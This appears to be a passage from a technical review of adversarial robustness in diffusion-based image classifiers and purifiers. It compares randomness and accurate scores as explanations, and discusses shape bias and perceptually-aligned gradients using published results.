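The case for randomness as the explanation comes mainly from work on diffusion purification. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* argues that purifiers withstand attacks largely because the attacker cannot know what noise they will draw. Its main test uses a purifier like DiffPure, which draws noise at the start and again at every denoising step. The attacker uses exact gradients under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and knows none, some or all of the noise in advance.

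| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27 |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41 |
| The noise drawn while denoising | 35.25 |
| All of it | 16.80 |

When the attacker knew all the noise, the purifier's accuracy fell by about 30 points, to 16.80%. That remaining accuracy doesn't depend on keeping the noise secret. For any particular draw of the noise, there is usually a small change to the image that causes a misclassification, but the most effective change differs from draw to draw.

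The robustness may still be real. If no single change to an image works for most draws of the noise, an attacker who has to commit to an image before the purifier draws its noise is at a disadvantage. The paper tested this by giving the attacker 128 fixed sets of noise and averaging the gradients over them. A step in the averaged direction raised the classifier's loss much less than a step aimed at one known set. But the paper took only a single gradient step and scaled it up, and an attack with hundreds of steps might still find a change that works for most of the 128 sets.

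The same paper distinguishes purification from randomised smoothing. A purifier usually answers after one random run, and each run can have sharp weaknesses even if the average behaviour is smooth. Randomised smoothing averages over many draws before it answers, so the smooth average is the classifier itself. A diffusion classifier also averages before it answers, though it averages errors instead of votes.

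As a result, its gradients hardly change between noise draws, with an average cosine similarity of 98.48%. An attacker who takes a small step of fixed length along the gradient for the wrong noise therefore gets about 98.5% of the increase in loss that the right noise would allow, so knowing the noise could hardly improve that step. It could help much more against DiffPure, whose gradients are far more random.

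The explanation that purification owes its robustness to randomness therefore applies poorly to the plain diffusion classifier. It may apply much better to likelihood maximisation, where an ordinary network's measured robustness depended almost entirely on choosing the noise levels at random.

A simple, direct test is still missing. Testers could fix one set of noise arrays, use it for every image and give it to the attacker. This would make the classifier deterministic, so they could run standard AutoAttack without averaging gradients. Based on the similarity figures, robust accuracy would probably barely change.

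### Swapping in a better diffusion model

If robustness comes from accurate scores, a better diffusion model should make a more robust classifier. No one has published a comparison of better and worse models as plain diffusion classifiers under attack, but two such comparisons exist for purifiers.

Chen and colleagues replaced the diffusion model in DiffPure with EDM, the newer model their own classifier uses. Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack did not meaningfully change, going from 43.75% to 42.27%. Under the ℓ2 attack it rose from 55.47% to 60.94%, but with 512 images this difference is less than two standard errors, so it may also be due to chance.

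*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* found larger differences under the ℓ∞ attack. With the same ordinary network after the purifier, robust accuracy was 47.27% for an early diffusion model, 55.96% for the one in DiffPure and 62.50% for EDM. But these purifiers also draw noise differently while denoising, and the paper's own results show how much that can matter. Chen and colleagues changed less at once, so their nearly flat result is more informative. Even so, a purifier passes its output to an ordinary network, whose weaknesses could hide an improvement in the scores.

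### Shapes, sketches and shortcuts

Other evidence concerns which image features the classifiers use. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested three text-to-image models on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They measured shape bias, which is the share of decisions that match the shape among all those that match either the shape or the texture. They also measured accuracy on 17 sets of unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs.

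| Classifier | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on unusual images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen (diffusion) | 99 | 71 |
| Stable Diffusion (diffusion) | 93 | 69 |
| Parti (autoregressive) | 92 | 58 |
| CLIP, one caption per class | 80 | 55 |
| CLIP, 80 captions per class | 57 | 71 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87 | 80 |
| ResNet-50 | 21 | 56 |
| ResNet-50 trained with diffusion noise | 57 | 57 |
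| ResNet-50 trained and tested with diffusion noise | 78 | 43 |

People choose the shape 96% of the time on average. If attacks mostly exploit fine texture, a classifier that relies on shape might be harder to fool.

The ResNet-50 rows are a useful control because they show the effect of adding noise to an ordinary discriminative network. Training with noise raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%, and adding noise at test time as well raised it to 78%. Noise therefore seems able to account for much of the preference for shape. This fits the thin-direction example, since noise hides fine texture long before it hides an object's outline. But a model can also develop this preference without noise. Parti predicts image tokens one after another, with no denoising, and its shape bias is almost the same as Stable Diffusion's.

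Shape bias and accuracy can also vary separately. Noise made the ResNet-50 rely more on shape without making it better at recognising unusual images. Parti and the two diffusion models rely on shape about equally, but Parti is 11 to 13 points less accurate. That gap could come from denoising, or from differences in training data, resolution and size.

The Purdue comparison of generative classifiers supports the same explanation, since its diffusion classifier recognised far more sketches than its autoregressive one. Chen, Inouye and Gao credit this robustness to denoising training rather than the generative objective, because both of their classifiers are generative. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* instead credits generative modelling itself, arguing that a model of the whole image cannot rely only on a convenient cue such as the background. The two explanations may apply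 to different failures, since a sketch changes texture throughout the image, while a shortcut fails when one misleading cue changes.

None of these tests involves an attacker, and a classifier that handles unusual images well can still fail under attack. The score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues had zero accuracy under attack, even though it was more accurate than a standard WideResNet (76.24% compared with 74.42%) on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions such as fog, blur and noise.

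Even the score-based classifier's small lead on corrupted images came from the noise corruptions. When Zimmermann and colleagues left out those three corruptions, it fell behind, with 75.71% against 80.21%. A network trained to remove noise should cope well with noisy images, so the lead is little evidence that it would cope with fog, and even less that it would resist an attacker. The evidence from shapes and sketches is therefore a reason to expect different features in a diffusion model, but it doesn't show that those features survive an attack.

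### Gradients that people can interpret

The gradients of ordinary networks usually look like random speckle, while those of robust networks often highlight the object in the picture. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains this difference in terms that also help compare the accounts of diffusion classifiers.

They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. In a picture of a bird, the signal might be the bird and the distractor the background. The signals of natural images form a thin surface in image space, the signal manifold. A classifier is off-manifold robust if random changes that leave this surface affect its output much less than changes along it. For a random change $u$, of which $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part that leaves the surface, the measure is

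$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]},$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output. A value of 0 means that the classifier ignores such changes completely.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small noise, a low $\rho$ is equivalent to gradients that lie mostly along the surface. They also prove that the gradients of an ideal Bayes classifier lie on the signal manifold. This second result is closely related to the cancellation in the score-difference argument, since the distractor affects every class equally and drops out.

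If real images fill only a thin surface, however, the ideal classifier is undefined everywhere else, including where attacks move the images. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use a perturbed distribution of the kind that denoising models represent. On this view, accurate scores and noise are hardly rival explanations. Even an exact model of noiseless images would not be enough, because the classifier needs an accurate difference between the classes after noise is added.

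In the thin-direction example, if the informative number is the signal and the 100 thin numbers are the distractor, the unblurred classifier has $\rho = 0.99$, so almost all of its sensitivity is to the distractor. Blurring with $\sigma = 0.1$ lowers $\rho$ to 0.02.

A classifier with a fairly low $\rho$ can still be fooled. In the original example with 101 numbers, the informative number had a weight of 8 and the other 100 had stray weights of 0.3. The attacker changed the label even though $\rho$ was only 0.12. The measure averages over random changes, but an attacker under an ℓ∞ limit can shift all 100 of the other numbers in the harmful direction at once.

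Srinivas and colleagues' experiments support the link for discriminative networks made robust by penalising large gradients, by randomised smoothing or by adversarial training. The more these networks ignored off-manifold changes, the more their gradients resembled the scores of a generative model. The researchers also found that excessive robustness can affect both accuracy and how closely the gradients resemble what people see.

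The same measurements on a diffusion classifier would help distinguish the two explanations. If accurate scores explain the robustness, log-odds gradients should be concentrated on the object at every noise level, whereas noise averaging could work even with speckled gradients at low noise levels, as long as they carry little weight. CIFAR-10 is not ideal for this test because its backgrounds often help identify the object; ships, for example, are usually on water. Images with objects pasted onto random backgrounds would separate signal from distractor more clearly.
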